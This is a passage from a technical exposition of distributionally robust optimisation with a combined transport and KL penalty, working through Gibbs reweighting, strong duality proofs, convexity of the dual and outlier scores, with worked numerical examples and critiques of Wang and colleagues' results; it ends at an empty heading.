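The outlier's weight rises from 0.10 to 8.166/18.113, or about 0.45, and the weight of each other point falls from 0.10 to 0.061. Under the new weights, the expected loss is 10.02 and the KL divergence is 0.408. Subtracting the penalty of 10 · 0.408 = 4.08 leaves 5.94. Keeping the weights equal gives the adversary 3.0, which is 2.94 less. This difference equals τ KL(P̂‖w*), consistent with the proof.

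Under the formula wᵢ* = (1/n) exp((fᵢ − V)/τ), a point gains weight if its adversarial loss exceeds the log-sum-exp V and loses weight if its loss is below V. In the example, V is 5.94. The outlier's loss is 15.06 above V, so its weight is multiplied by exp(1.506) = 4.51, while the ordinary points' losses are 4.94 below V, so their weights are multiplied by 0.61. V depends on all the losses, so it changes during training.

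Exponential weights are specific to the KL penalty. For other divergences of the same family, Birrell and Ebrahimi derive a dual with one more variable to minimise over, a shift subtracted from every adversarial loss. With KL, minimising over the shift gives the log-sum-exp in closed form. With the α-divergences, which include half the χ² divergence at α = 2, the weights follow a power of the shifted loss and are exactly zero for points whose loss is low enough.

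If the penalty were half the χ² divergence instead of KL, the weight would grow linearly with the loss. In the example at τ = 10, the outlier would have a weight of 0.28 instead of 0.45. At τ = 1, it would have all the weight. Under KL, the nine ordinary points have positive weight at any temperature, though at τ = 1 their combined weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

### Adversarial losses by hand

For some losses and costs, we can calculate f_λ exactly. Take a linear loss L(ξ) = a · ξ + b, the squared cost c(ξ, ζ) = ‖ξ − ζ‖², and an unbounded data space. If the adversary moves ζ by a displacement δ, the net value is

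a · ζ + b + a · δ − λ‖δ‖².

Setting the gradient with respect to δ to zero gives δ = a/(2λ). The move raises the loss by ‖a‖²/(2λ) and costs half of that, so

f_λ(ζ) = L(ζ) + ‖a‖²/(4λ).

Every point moves the same distance in the same direction and gains the same amount. Adding the same constant to every adversarial loss leaves the weights unchanged and raises the log-sum-exp by that constant. If the slope a is the parameter vector θ, letting the adversary move points therefore adds a penalty of ‖θ‖²/(4λ) on the size of the parameters.

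Many other losses depend on the data only through a linear score u = a · ξ. For these the search for a destination has a single dimension, however many features the data have. To change the score by s, the cheapest displacement is along a, with length |s|/‖a‖ and squared cost s²/‖a‖². If ℓ(u) is the loss at score u, then

f_λ(ζ) = sup over s of { ℓ(u + s) − λ s²/‖a‖² }, with u = a · ζ.

*Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) uses this reduction for a more general quadratic cost, whose matrix can vary between data points.

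For the squared loss ℓ(u) = u², let κ = λ/‖a‖². If κ > 1, the best change in score is s = u/(κ − 1), and

f_λ(ζ) = u² · κ/(κ − 1).

The adversary multiplies every loss by the same factor, so points with higher losses gain more in absolute terms. If κ < 1, the loss grows faster than the cost, and f_λ is infinite at every point. λ must therefore stay above ‖a‖², which depends on the model.

In this case movement makes the reweighting steeper. Suppose the data are single numbers, the model predicts 0, and the loss is ξ². Nine points lie at 1 and the outlier lies at √21 (about 4.58), which reproduces the losses of 1 and 21 in the example. With λ = 2 and β = 5, the temperature is again 10. The adversary now moves each point to twice its value. This quadruples the point's loss at a transport cost of twice the original loss, so the adversarial losses are 2 and 42. Doubling every loss has the same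 effect on the weights as halving the temperature. The outlier's weight rises from 0.45 to 0.86, and the log-sum-exp rises from 5.94 to 20.5.

With the plain distance as the cost, points may not move at all. A loss has Lipschitz constant K if its values at two points never differ by more than K times the distance between them. For such a loss and c(ξ, ζ) = ‖ξ − ζ‖,

L(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ζ‖ ≤ L(ζ) + (K − λ)‖ξ − ζ‖.

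If λ ≥ K, the right-hand side is at most L(ζ), and the destination ξ = ζ attains this value, so f_λ(ζ) = L(ζ). No move gains more than its transport cost, and the adversary only reweights. With a squared cost, f_λ(ζ) > L(ζ) wherever the loss has a non-zero slope, because the gain from a short move is proportional to its length and the cost is proportional to the length squared. If the loss is K-Lipschitz, the net gain is still at most K²/(4λ), since this is the maximum of K d − λd² over all distances d.

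Under a distance cost, λ thus has a threshold, which is ‖θ‖ for the logistic loss with fixed labels. Above it, the adversary moves no points. Below it, the loss rises faster than the cost once a point is misclassified badly enough, so on an unbounded space the adversary can move points arbitrarily far. A linear loss whose slope has norm greater than λ has the same problem at every point.

In the regression experiments of Wang and colleagues, the adversary moves no points. The loss is the absolute error |θ · x − y|, whose Lipschitz constant is the length of the vector (θ, −1), and the outlier score adds a slope of 5. Since λ is 10, no point moves as long as that vector has a length of at most 5. Wang and colleagues prove this with convex conjugates and a minimax theorem, but the inequality above is enough. The training objective then depends only on the losses and scores at the original points,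 and λ affects it only through the temperature. The transport cost has no effect on the objective, so any resistance to outliers in those runs must come from the weights and the score.

### Large and small β

The adversarial losses depend on λ but not on β, so changing β at a fixed λ changes only the temperature. Kuhn and colleagues state both limits for the entropic risk measure. As β goes to infinity, the log-sum-exp tends to the average of the adversarial losses,

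(1/n) Σᵢ f_λ(ζᵢ).

As β goes to infinity, the KL penalty rules out reweighting, and the formula reduces to the one for a penalty on transport alone. As β goes to zero, reweighting is no longer penalized, so the adversary puts all the weight on a single point with the largest adversarial loss, and the log-sum-exp tends to that loss, maxᵢ f_λ(ζᵢ).

The ten-point example, still without movement, runs between these two extremes.

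| τ | Log-sum-exp | Outlier's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10.25 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 5.94 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 4.17 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 3.19 | 0.12 |

Simple approximations hold at each end. When τ is large, the log-sum-exp is roughly the mean plus the variance divided by 2τ. The variance of the ten losses is 36, so at τ = 100 this gives 3.18, against an exact value of 3.19. When τ is small, the average of the exponentials is at least 1/n times the largest of them, and so

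maxᵢ fᵢ − τ log n ≤ V ≤ maxᵢ fᵢ.

At τ = 1 the lower bound is 21 − 2.30 = 18.70, which matches the exact value to two decimal places. The largest loss dominates when τ log n is small compared with the gap between that loss and the rest.

Whether a temperature is high depends on the scale of the losses. If two points' adversarial losses differ by τ, their weights differ by a factor of e (about 2.72). The regression experiments use λ = 10 and β = 6, so τ is 60, and a difference of 6 in adversarial loss changes the relative weight by only about 11%.

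Changing λ, unlike changing β, alters both the adversarial losses and the temperature. As λ goes to infinity at a fixed β, the penalties prevent both moving and reweighting, and the objective tends to the plain average of L over the training points, which is ordinary training if there is no outlier score. As λ goes to zero, both penalties vanish, and on a bounded space the objective tends to the largest value of L anywhere in the space, even far from any data.

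### Training without the logarithm

Training minimises the log-sum-exp over the parameters θ. For fixed λ and β, τ is a positive constant and the logarithm is strictly increasing, so τ log A(θ) is smallest exactly where A(θ) is smallest. It is therefore enough to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ exp(f_λ(ζᵢ)/τ).

Wang and colleagues also drop the factor 1/n, which makes no difference to the minimiser either.

For instance, a second model with a loss of 5 on all ten points has a log-sum-exp of 5, which is lower than the 5.94 of the model in the example. Without the logarithm, the values are exp(0.5) = 1.65 and 1.81, so the ranking is the same. The plain average reverses it, with 5 for the second model and 3 for the first. At this temperature, the training objective is lower for the second model because it fits the outlier better, even though it is worse on the other nine points.

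Dropping the logarithm and the factor τ preserves the minimiser but changes the value of the objective. The value 1.81 is not in units of loss, so a user who wants a bound on the worst-case loss has to restore both. The shortcut also fails if training optimises λ as well, as it does in the constrained problem. For positive losses, the average exponential falls as τ rises, from 1.81 at τ = 10 to 1.23 at τ = 20, and approaches 1 for very large τ whatever the model. Minimising it over λ would therefore push λ to infinity.

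Without the logarithm, the objective is a sum with a separate term for each training point. Wang and colleagues use this separation in their work on federated learning, where clients such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Their adversary also chooses how much weight each client receives. Because the logarithm is increasing, removing it does not affect that choice either, and the objective becomes a weighted sum with one term per client. Each client can then calculate its term from its own data and send the server only an updated model and one number.

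## When is the dual only a bound, and when is it exact?

Fixing the price λ leaves open how far the adversary will go. A user who wants protection against every distribution within a given distance sets the radius ρ instead. The adversary then solves the constrained problem

S(ρ) = sup over P of { E_P[L(θ, ξ)] : UW(P‖P̂) ≤ ρ },

where L is again the loss ℓ, or ℓ − h if there is an outlier score. The log-sum-exp from the penalised problem is still useful here. As a function of the price, it is

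G(λ) = λβ log[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(f_λ(ζᵢ)/(λβ)) ],

and G(0) is its limit as λ falls to zero, the supremum of L over the data space. The dual of the constrained problem is

inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + G(λ) }.

The dual replaces the unknown distribution in the constrained problem with one unknown number. Weak duality means the dual value is at least S(ρ), and strong duality means the two are equal.

### Weak duality

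Suppose that the adversary has an opponent, who chooses λ ≥ 0 to make the quantity E_P[L] + λ(ρ − UW(P‖P̂)) as small as possible. If P lies within the radius, the bracket is not negative, so the opponent picks λ = 0 and leaves E_P[L]. If P lies outside, the opponent can push the quantity to −∞ by raising λ. The constrained problem is therefore

S(ρ) = sup over P of inf over λ ≥ 0 of { E_P[L] + λ(ρ − UW(P‖P̂)) }.

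In this version the opponent moves second and knows P. If the adversary moves second instead, the value can only rise or stay the same. This is the max-min inequality, and it gives

S(ρ) ≤ inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + sup over P of { E_P[L] − λ UW(P‖P̂) } }.

The inner supremum is the value G(λ) of the penalised problem, so the right-hand side is the dual. Wang and colleagues prove weak duality this way, and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* does the same for plain transport. The proof doesn't require L to be concave or smooth.

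Every λ gives a valid upper bound. In the ten-point example, with nine losses of 1 and an outlier with a loss of 21, let β = 1 and suppose that, for any λ of 1 or more, no move raises the loss by more than λ times its transport cost. For a radius of 0.408, the best λ is 10, which gives an upper bound of 10.0. Both λ = 5 and λ = 20 give 12.3, so missing the best λ by a factor of two raises the bound by 23% here.

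Training on the dual therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case value of L, whether or not strong duality holds. With an outlier score, the bound applies to the loss minus the score. If there were a gap, the model would be more conservative than its radius implies, but the worst case would still not exceed the bound. Under strong duality the bound is tight, so the dual adds no conservatism beyond what the chosen radius implies.

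### The proof for concave losses

Wang and colleagues prove strong duality when L is differentiable and concave in ξ, the cost is differentiable and strongly convex in the destination, and the optimal λ is positive. Strong convexity means the cost curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic, so the squared distance qualifies but the plain distance does not. In the abstract, they mention only smoothness conditions, but their proof also relies on concavity.

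The proof constructs a worst-case distribution and checks that it is within the radius. Under these assumptions, on a convex data space, each training point ζᵢ has exactly one best destination ξᵢ at price λ. Let P_λ be the worst-case distribution of the penalised problem, which puts the exponential weight wᵢ on ξᵢ. The adversary's spending on this distribution is

s(λ) = Σᵢ wᵢ c(ξᵢ, ζᵢ) + β Σᵢ wᵢ log(n wᵢ).

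Now differentiate the dual objective v(λ) = λρ + G(λ). When λ changes slightly, the envelope theorem allows us to ignore the change in the best destination, so the derivative of f_λ(ζᵢ) is −c(ξᵢ, ζᵢ). Writing A for the average of the exponentials, we get

v′(λ) = ρ + β log A − (1/λ) Σᵢ wᵢ L(ξᵢ).

Since log(n wᵢ) = f_λ(ζᵢ)/(λβ) − log A and f_λ(ζᵢ) = L(ξᵢ) − λc(ξᵢ, ζᵢ), the last two terms add up to −s(λ). The derivative is therefore the budget minus the spending:

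v′(λ) = ρ − s(λ).

If the minimum of v is at some λ* > 0, the derivative is zero there, and the adversary spends exactly ρ. UW is the cheapest way to reach a distribution, so the distance to P_λ* is at most ρ, and P_λ* is in the ambiguity set. Rearranging the equation v′(λ*) = 0 gives

Σᵢ wᵢ L(ξᵢ) = λ*ρ + λ*β log A = v(λ*).

A distribution in the ambiguity set thus reaches the dual value. Weak duality implies that none can exceed it, so the primal and dual problems have the same value.

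In the ten-point example with ρ = 0.408, the best λ is 10. The expected loss under the worst-case weights is 10.02, and β log A is 0.594. The budget used is therefore 10.02/10 − 0.594 = 0.408, which equals ρ.

The theorem is correct, but some lines of the printed proof contain slips:

- The second, third and fourth lines of the weak duality proof leave out the factor β on the KL term, and the fifth line restores it.
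- In the feasibility check, the average inside the logarithm changes from the training distribution P̂ to the reweighted one. In the ten-point example, this would make the distance −0.45, which is impossible.
- The last line omits the logarithm. In the example, this would make the worst-case loss 22.2, although no point has a loss above 21.
- The proof has ℓ in several places where it needs L. If there is an outlier score, the dual equals the worst case of ℓ − h, not that of ℓ.

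The concavity assumption is a greater limitation, because common losses are convex in the data. In the regression experiments of Wang and colleagues, L is an absolute error minus five times a distance, and it isn't concave because it has a convex kink wherever the error is zero. The hinge loss minus a quadratic score in their classification experiments has the same kind of kink. A logistic loss minus the same quadratic score is concave in the inputs only if ‖θ‖² is at most 8, and in their logistic experiments the true parameter vector has length 10. So the theorem doesn't cover the settings they tested. Their training runs are unaffected, because they solve the penalised problem, which doesn't need concavity.

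### Equality without concavity

A different proof does not assume that the loss is concave. It relies instead on how the worst case S(ρ) changes with the radius ρ. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) developed it for plain transport in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. It also works for UW, because the only property of the distance it uses is convexity in P.

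First, S is a concave function of ρ. Suppose P₁ lies within radius ρ₁ and P₂ within radius ρ₂. Because UW is convex, a mixture of the two with shares t and 1 − t lies within radius tρ₁ + (1 − t)ρ₂, and its expected loss is the same mixture of their expected losses. S at that radius is therefore at least tS(ρ₁) + (1 − t)S(ρ₂). S also never decreases, since a larger radius gives the adversary more choice.

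Next, an adversary who pays λ per unit of distance can decide how much distance to buy and then choose the best distribution within it. Hence

G(λ) = sup over ρ ≥ 0 of { S(ρ) − λρ }.

This operation is the Legendre transform, or conjugate, of S, up to signs. Applying it a second time recovers S, and we can see why with a tangent line. Take any radius ρ₀ > 0 where S is finite. A concave function has a straight line that touches it at ρ₀ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ₀ be the slope of that line, which is not negative because S never decreases. The difference S(ρ) − λ₀ρ is then largest at ρ₀, so

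G(λ₀) = S(ρ₀) − λ₀ρ₀, or S(ρ₀) = λ₀ρ₀ + G(λ₀).

The dual at λ₀ therefore equals the worst case, and by weak duality no other λ gives a lower value. If S is infinite at ρ₀, the dual is also infinite by weak duality. So strong duality holds at every radius above zero, whether or not the loss is concave, and λ₀ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius.

In the ten-point example with β = 1, the curve S passes through these points:

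| Radius ρ | Best λ (slope of S) | Worst-case loss S(ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100 | 3.39 |
| 0.073 | 20 | 5.64 |
| 0.408 | 10 | 10.02 |
| 1.584 | 5 | 18.17 |
| 2.303 | 1 | 21.00 |

Another small example shows how the first proof can fail when the loss is not concave. Suppose every training point lies at 0, the data space is the interval from 0 to 1, the loss is ξ², and the transport cost is the distance moved. Reweighting has no effect because all the points are identical. The adversary moves nothing when the multiplier λ is above 1 and moves everything to 1 when λ is below 1, so the dual objective is λρ + max(0, 1 − λ). For a radius ρ of 0.25, its minimum is 0.25, at λ = 1, where the average distance moved jumps from 1 to 0 and the objective has no derivative. If the adversary must send every point to the same destination, the best it can do within the radius is to move all the mass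 to 0.25, which gives an expected loss of only 0.0625. It can reach the dual value of 0.25 at the same average transport cost by moving a quarter of the mass to 1 and leaving the rest at 0.

The same example shows how a computed dual can fail to be an upper bound. An uphill search that starts at the training point never leaves 0, because the transport cost of a short move exceeds its gain, so the computed adversarial loss is 0 for every λ. Minimising λρ + 0 over λ then gives 0, below the true worst case of 0.25. Weak duality holds for the exact f_λ, but a search that misses the best destination underestimates f_λ and lowers the reported bound.

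### What other proofs assume

Birrell and Ebrahimi prove strong duality for their wider class of distances at every positive radius. Their dual has the radius ρ/β and the cost c/β, and substituting λβ for their multiplier turns it into the formula above. As in their penalised result, the loss must be bounded below or above. They also assume that the negative part of the loss has a finite average under the reference distribution and that leaving a point in place has zero transport cost, c(ζ, ζ) = 0.

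The proof relies on Slater's condition, a standard criterion in convex optimisation that guarantees strong duality if some candidate satisfies the constraint with strict inequality. Here P̂ itself does, because its distance from P̂ is zero and the radius is positive.

The requirement that L be bounded on one side matters when there is an outlier score and the data space is unbounded. In the regression experiments of Wang and colleagues, L is |θ̄ · ξ| − 5‖ξ − ξ̄‖, where θ̄ is (θ, −1) and ξ̄ is an estimate of the clean mean. If ‖θ̄‖ is at most 5, the score grows at least as fast as the loss, so L never exceeds |θ̄ · ξ̄| and the theorem applies. If ‖θ̄‖ is above 5, L is unbounded in both directions.

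Equality still holds with n training points. Suppose we restrict the adversary to distributions with finitely many atoms, whose expected loss is always finite. These distributions form a convex set, and the restriction leaves the penalised value at G(λ), because each training point needs only one destination with a value close to f_λ. The tangent argument then gives equality for the restricted adversary. By weak duality, an unrestricted adversary can do no better.

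*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) extends this theory by restating the dual for losses that are bounded below, with any reference distribution and any radius above zero. Since the reference can be either the population or a sample, Birrell and Shen can compare the population and sample problems through their duals.

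The other paper concerns a framework that Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) built in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* to cover both reweighting and transport. The framework attaches a weight to every data point and lets the adversary change both the weight and the point, provided that the weights still average one. Some versions require the weights to average one separately for each value of the data. Birrell and Ebrahimi note that, for KL and related divergences, a particular cost function in this framework gives the same dual as theirs.

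Blanchet and colleagues proved duality for compact spaces (closed and bounded ones, for ordinary numerical data) and conjectured that their theorem fails without this assumption. Chen and Roth (2026) confirm this with a counterexample in *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport*. The data have a finite mean and infinite variance, and the adversary can change only the weights, which must average one at each data value. No permitted change affects the expected loss, so the true worst case is 0. But the dual is infinite for every choice of multipliers, because there is one multiplier for each data value and the multipliers must stay bounded while the loss does not.

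The UW problem avoids this failure because its only such condition is that the total weight must be one. Chen and Roth prove equality for finitely many conditions if the worst case is finite and three reference plans exist. The first must satisfy the conditions with budget to spare, and the other two must violate them at a finite cost, one from above and one from below. For UW, the three plans leave every point in place and set all the weights to 1, 2 and ½ respectively.

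Chen and Roth's general proof repairs plans that slightly break the constraints. For example, if a plan costs ρ + δ, mixing in a share δ/(ρ + δ) of the plan that changes nothing brings the cost down to ρ. As δ goes to 0, so do that share and the loss given up by the repair. At ρ = 0, the share is 1 for any δ > 0, so the repair discards the whole plan.

### Is the dual convex in λ?

The dual is convex in λ whatever the shape of the loss, although Wang and colleagues write that it is not convex in general and give this as one reason for switching from the constrained problem to the penalised one. Their own formula for the penalised problem defines G(λ) as the supremum over P of E_P[L] − λ UW(P‖P̂). For each P, this expression is a straight line in λ, and a supremum of straight lines is convex. The dual adds λρ to G(λ), which keeps it convex.

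In the ten-point example, G is 18.70, 10.25, 5.94, 4.17 and 3.19 at λ = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100. The slopes between neighbouring values are −2.11, −0.86, −0.18 and −0.01, which increase throughout, as convexity requires.

Birrell and Ebrahimi prove more generally that the dual objective is jointly convex in λ and the extra shift variable that other divergences require. The proof uses the fact that if H(t) is convex, then λH(t/λ) is jointly convex in λ and t for positive λ. For KL, minimising over the shift gives the log-sum-exp, which is convex in λ because minimising a jointly convex function over one variable leaves a convex function of the other.

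Convexity can also extend to the model parameters. If the loss is convex in θ, then E_P[L(θ, ξ)] − λ UW(P‖P̂) is jointly convex in θ and λ for each P, so its supremum over P is too. The outlier score does not depend on θ, so it does not affect convexity. Absolute error, the hinge loss and the logistic loss are convex in the parameters of a linear model, so the constrained problem is jointly convex in all three of Wang and colleagues' experimental settings.

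Wang and colleagues are right that the dual can be hard to evaluate. In general f_λ has no closed form, so each new value of λ requires a new search for where the adversary moves each data point. But for a fixed model, the search over λ is easy because the problem is convex in λ. The adversary's cost falls as λ rises, so a user can raise λ when that cost exceeds ρ and lower it when the cost is below ρ.

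### When the optimal λ is zero

Wang and colleagues' theorem leaves out the case λ* = 0. They say this case arises only when the radius is very large, which they consider out of scope for most applications. We can calculate how large the radius has to be.

On a closed and bounded data space, a continuous L has a maximiser ξ*. The worst the adversary can do is to send all the mass there. The cheapest way to do so combines reweighting and moving, and its price follows from the Gibbs formula, with −c(ξ*, ζᵢ) in place of the losses and β as the temperature:

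ρ_max = −β log[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−c(ξ*, ζᵢ)/β) ].

If ρ is at least ρ_max, the worst case is L(ξ*), the largest value of L. The dual objective at λ = 0 is G(0) = L(ξ*), so strong duality holds here too and λ = 0 is optimal. If ρ is below ρ_max and ξ* is the only maximiser, the worst case is below L(ξ*) and the optimal λ is positive. If L has several maximisers, the cost to the nearest one replaces c(ξ*, ζᵢ).

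In the earlier example, the training points are 0, 1 and 10, and the transport cost is the distance. Suppose that L is largest at 10. With transport alone, moving all the mass to 10 has a transport cost of 6.33. The combined distance is 5.25 for β = 10, 1.10 for β = 1 and 0.11 for β = 0.1, so a modest radius is enough for λ* = 0 when β is small.

If the maximiser is itself a training point, ρ_max is at most β log n, as for any distribution on the training points. This bound is 6.9β for 1,000 points, far more than the 0.105β needed to remove outliers that make up 10% of the data. But the radius must also cover sampling error, which does not shrink with β. In the earlier case of 10,000 points in ten dimensions, that error was about 0.4. At β = 0.04, ρ_max is at most 0.37, so a radius that covers the sampling error gives λ* = 0.

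In that case the objective depends on the training data only through an outlier score estimated from them, so the model does not learn which points are common. Checking that the optimal λ is positive is therefore a useful test of the choice of β and ρ.

A λ close to zero also causes numerical trouble, because the exponents f_λ(ζᵢ)/(λβ) become huge. As a remedy, Birrell and Ebrahimi suggest adding a penalty κ UW(P‖P̂) to the constrained problem, which their theorem allows. The total multiplier on UW is then λ + κ, which is never below κ.

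### When the radius is zero

If every move has a positive cost, the ambiguity set at ρ = 0 contains only P̂, so S(0) is the average of L over the training points. The tangent argument doesn't cover this radius, because S isn't defined for ρ < 0 and can jump at 0.

Suppose the data are real numbers, the loss is ξ², and the cost is the distance |ξ − ζ|. The loss grows faster than the cost, so

f_λ(ζ) = sup over ξ of { ξ² − λ|ξ − ζ| } = ∞

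for every λ and every ζ. The dual is infinite at every radius, including zero, while S(0) is the average of the squares and is finite.

S(ρ) is also infinite for any radius above zero, even though the training loss is finite, so strong duality holds there. The adversary can move a share ρ/d of the mass by a distance d, which keeps the transport cost at ρ but raises the expected loss by about ρd, which has no limit as d grows. If all the data lie at 0 and ρ is 0.01, moving a share of 0.00001 a distance of 1,000 gives an expected loss of 10, and moving a share of 0.00000001 a distance of a million gives 10,000.

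The worst case can jump at radius zero even when the loss is bounded. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a single data point at 0 and a loss that is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The worst case is 0 at radius zero and 1 at any larger radius, while the dual gives 1 at every radius, including zero. For plain transport, they show that S has no jump at zero if the increase in loss from ζ to ξ is at most φ(c(ξ, ζ)), where φ is a continuous concave function with φ(0) = 0. With a finite training set, the same condition also rules out a jump for UW, since a small KL budget can change the n weights only slightly.

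The squared loss fails this condition when the cost is the distance, because a concave φ grows at most linearly. It satisfies the condition when the cost is the squared distance, because moving a point ζ by a distance d raises the loss by at most 2|ζ|d + d². On a bounded data space with a continuous L, the dual also equals the training average at ρ = 0, but the objective G(λ) usually reaches that value only in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

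## Does the objective give outliers more weight or less?

Without outside knowledge, the objective gives outliers more weight, because the worst-case weights rise with the adversarial loss and a good model usually fits an outlier badly. The gradient of the log-sum-exp is the average of the points' gradients under these weights, so a point with more weight has more influence on the model. In the ten-point example, the outlier has a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.10 in ordinary training.

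With the KL penalty, taking weight off outliers adds little to the distance, but this only brings the clean distribution closer to the observed one. In training, the adversary chooses the distribution, and the ambiguity set also contains distributions with more outliers. A distance that is robust to outliers therefore does not by itself make the training objective robust to them.

Birrell and Ebrahimi want this effect for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues write that the same exponential reweighting reduces the influence of outliers, but it does so only after they change the loss.

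### Subtracting an outlier score

The change is to replace the loss ℓ by L = ℓ − h, where the outlier score h(ξ) is large at suspected outliers. If the adversary moves nothing, the weight of a point becomes proportional to

exp(ℓ(θ, ζᵢ)/τ) · exp(−h(ζᵢ)/τ).

The first factor still gives more weight to badly fitted points, and the second reduces the weight of suspicious ones. In the ten-point example, nine points have a loss of 1, the outlier has a loss of 21, and τ is 10. Suppose h is 0 at the nine points and the transport cost is still too high to justify moving any point.

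| Score h at the outlier | Outlier's weight | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 5.94 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 0.002 | −0.03 |

A score of h = 20 cancels the outlier's extra loss, so every point gets equal weight, as in ordinary training. The outlier gets less weight than a normal point only if its score exceeds its extra loss. If the score is below that level, lowering the temperature τ gives the outlier even more weight. Halving τ to 5 raises the outlier's weight from 0.23 to 0.45 at h = 10, but lowers it from 0.04 to 0.015 at h = 30.

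In ordinary training, subtracting the score from the loss doesn't change the best model, because the score doesn't depend on θ and only shifts the average loss by a constant. The KL penalty puts the loss inside an exponential, where subtracting the score changes each example's weight. Without the score, the same exponential also gives outliers too much weight.

A fixed score may also stop being enough as training proceeds, because a model that fits the clean points better often fits the outlier worse. With h = 30, the outlier gets more than its original weight of 0.10 once its loss is more than 30 above that of the other points. The score therefore has to exceed the outlier's extra loss under the good models that training is meant to find.

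The source of the score depends on the application. In their later paper on federated learning, Wang and colleagues suggest that a medical score could flag biomarker values outside the physiologically plausible range. They also suggest that, for a model intended for young people, the score could increase with a patient's age, so that older patients' records count as outliers. Those records may be accurate, so this score reflects a decision about whom the model is for.

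### Scoring by distance from an estimated centre

For regression, Wang and colleagues use

h(ξ) = λ₂‖ξ − ξ̄‖,

where ξ = (x, y) is a data point with its output included, ξ̄ is an estimate of the clean mean, and λ₂ sets the strength of the score. They estimate ξ̄ from the contaminated data with the procedure of Nietert and colleagues, a trimmed mean. It takes each coordinate separately, discards the most extreme values and averages the rest.

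The estimated centre may be as far from the true mean as an ordinary data point. Nietert and colleagues assume that the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction and that at most a third of the points are corrupt. With high probability, the error is then at most a constant times √d, plus a term for small shifts of the clean points, and a typical clean point can itself lie √d from the mean. A more elaborate method, iterative filtering, removes the dependence on d, but it needs more data and computing time and is guaranteed to work only when at most one twelfth of the points are corrupt.

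A rough estimate of the centre is good enough for the score. If ξ̄ is off by a distance e, each score is off by at most λ₂e, so the ratio of two points' weights changes by a factor of at most exp(2λ₂e/τ). For the regression settings λ₂ = 5 and τ = 60, an error of 3 gives a factor of at most 1.65. This is unimportant for an outlier 60 units away, whose weight is multiplied by exp(−5), or 0.007. The trimming requires a guess at the contamination fraction, but Wang and colleagues got almost the same excess risk with guesses of 5%, 10% and 20% when the truth was 10%. Their outliers lie on both sides of the clean data, so the errors they cause partly cancel, and a single cluster on one side would be a harder test.

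The centre is computed from the contaminated data, so the outside knowledge here is the assumption that the clean data form one cloud around it. The method treats a genuine minority far from the centre the same way as a set of typing errors. A distance score also helps little against wrong labels in classification, because a mislabelled image near the centre has a high loss and a low score, which raises its weight.

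### How strong the score must be

For absolute-error regression, we can calculate the λ₂ that makes distant outliers harmless. Write θ̄ = (θ, −1), so that the loss is |θ̄ · ξ|, and suppose for now that the adversary moves nothing. At a distance R from the centre, the loss is at most |θ̄ · ξ̄| + ‖θ̄‖R, and the score is λ₂R. Hence

L(θ, ζ) ≤ |θ̄ · ξ̄| − (λ₂ − ‖θ̄‖)R.

If λ₂ > ‖θ̄‖, L falls without limit as R grows in any direction. The point's weight then shrinks exponentially, while its gradient grows at most in proportion to R, so its effect on the model tends to zero. If λ₂ < ‖θ̄‖, the loss grows faster than the score in some directions, and a single outlier far enough out in one of them gets nearly all the weight.

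If λ ≥ λ₂ + ‖θ̄‖, the adversary moves nothing, because the slope of L never exceeds λ. Together, the two conditions require λ₂ to lie between ‖θ̄‖ and λ − ‖θ̄‖.

Wang and colleagues varied λ₂ and kept β at 6. In their experiment, 10% of the points are outliers, with inputs multiplied by 8 and outputs by −64. Plain Wasserstein DRO had an excess risk of 3.008, and their method had the following excess risks.

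| λ₂ | Excess risk at λ = 8 | Excess risk at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.914 | 5.381 |
| 1 | 1.340 | 0.882 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Without the score, the method performs worse than the plain DRO it was meant to improve. Wang and colleagues explain that this is because the ambiguity set includes distributions with worse outliers. This is the clearest evidence that the distance alone does not protect against outliers.

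The design resembles that of Nietert and colleagues, in which the true coefficient vector has length 1. If the same holds here, ‖θ̄‖ at the true model is √2 ≈ 1.41, and the excess risk falls where the threshold predicts, between λ₂ = 1 and λ₂ = 2. Under the same assumption, a model that always predicts zero would have an excess risk of about 0.80, and every figure in the first two rows is worse than that.

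The jump is also large because equal weights already put the regression close to a tipping point. The outliers make up 0.1 of the data and pull 8 times as hard as clean points, a total of 0.8 against 0.9 for the clean points. In a large sample, ordinary absolute-error regression would therefore only just recover the right model, and raising the outliers' weight by an eighth would be enough to make it fail. At λ = 8 and the true model, an outlier of typical size has 3.3 times the weight of a clean point when λ₂ is 0, 1.1 times when it is 1, and 0.35 times when it is 2. So the score only has to push the outliers' weight below the tipping point, and at λ₂ = 2 the outliers keep a fair amount of weight without doing much harm.

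The lower rows of the table raise a different question. At λ = 4, only λ₂ = 2 lies in the range between ‖θ̄‖ and λ − ‖θ̄‖, which is 1.41 to 2.59. Above that range, the adversary gains by moving suspicious points towards the centre, where their score is lower. If λ₂ is at least λ + ‖θ̄‖, the best destination for every point is the centre itself, and

f_λ(ζ) = |θ̄ · ξ̄| − λ‖ζ − ξ̄‖.

This applies at λ₂ = 8 and λ = 4 to every model with ‖θ̄‖ up to 4. The objective then depends on the model only through its error at ξ̄, and that one error cannot determine ten coefficients. An exact solution would therefore be unlikely to reach the reported excess risk of 0.063. That figure probably comes from the simpler formula that assumes no movement.

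### Quadratic scores

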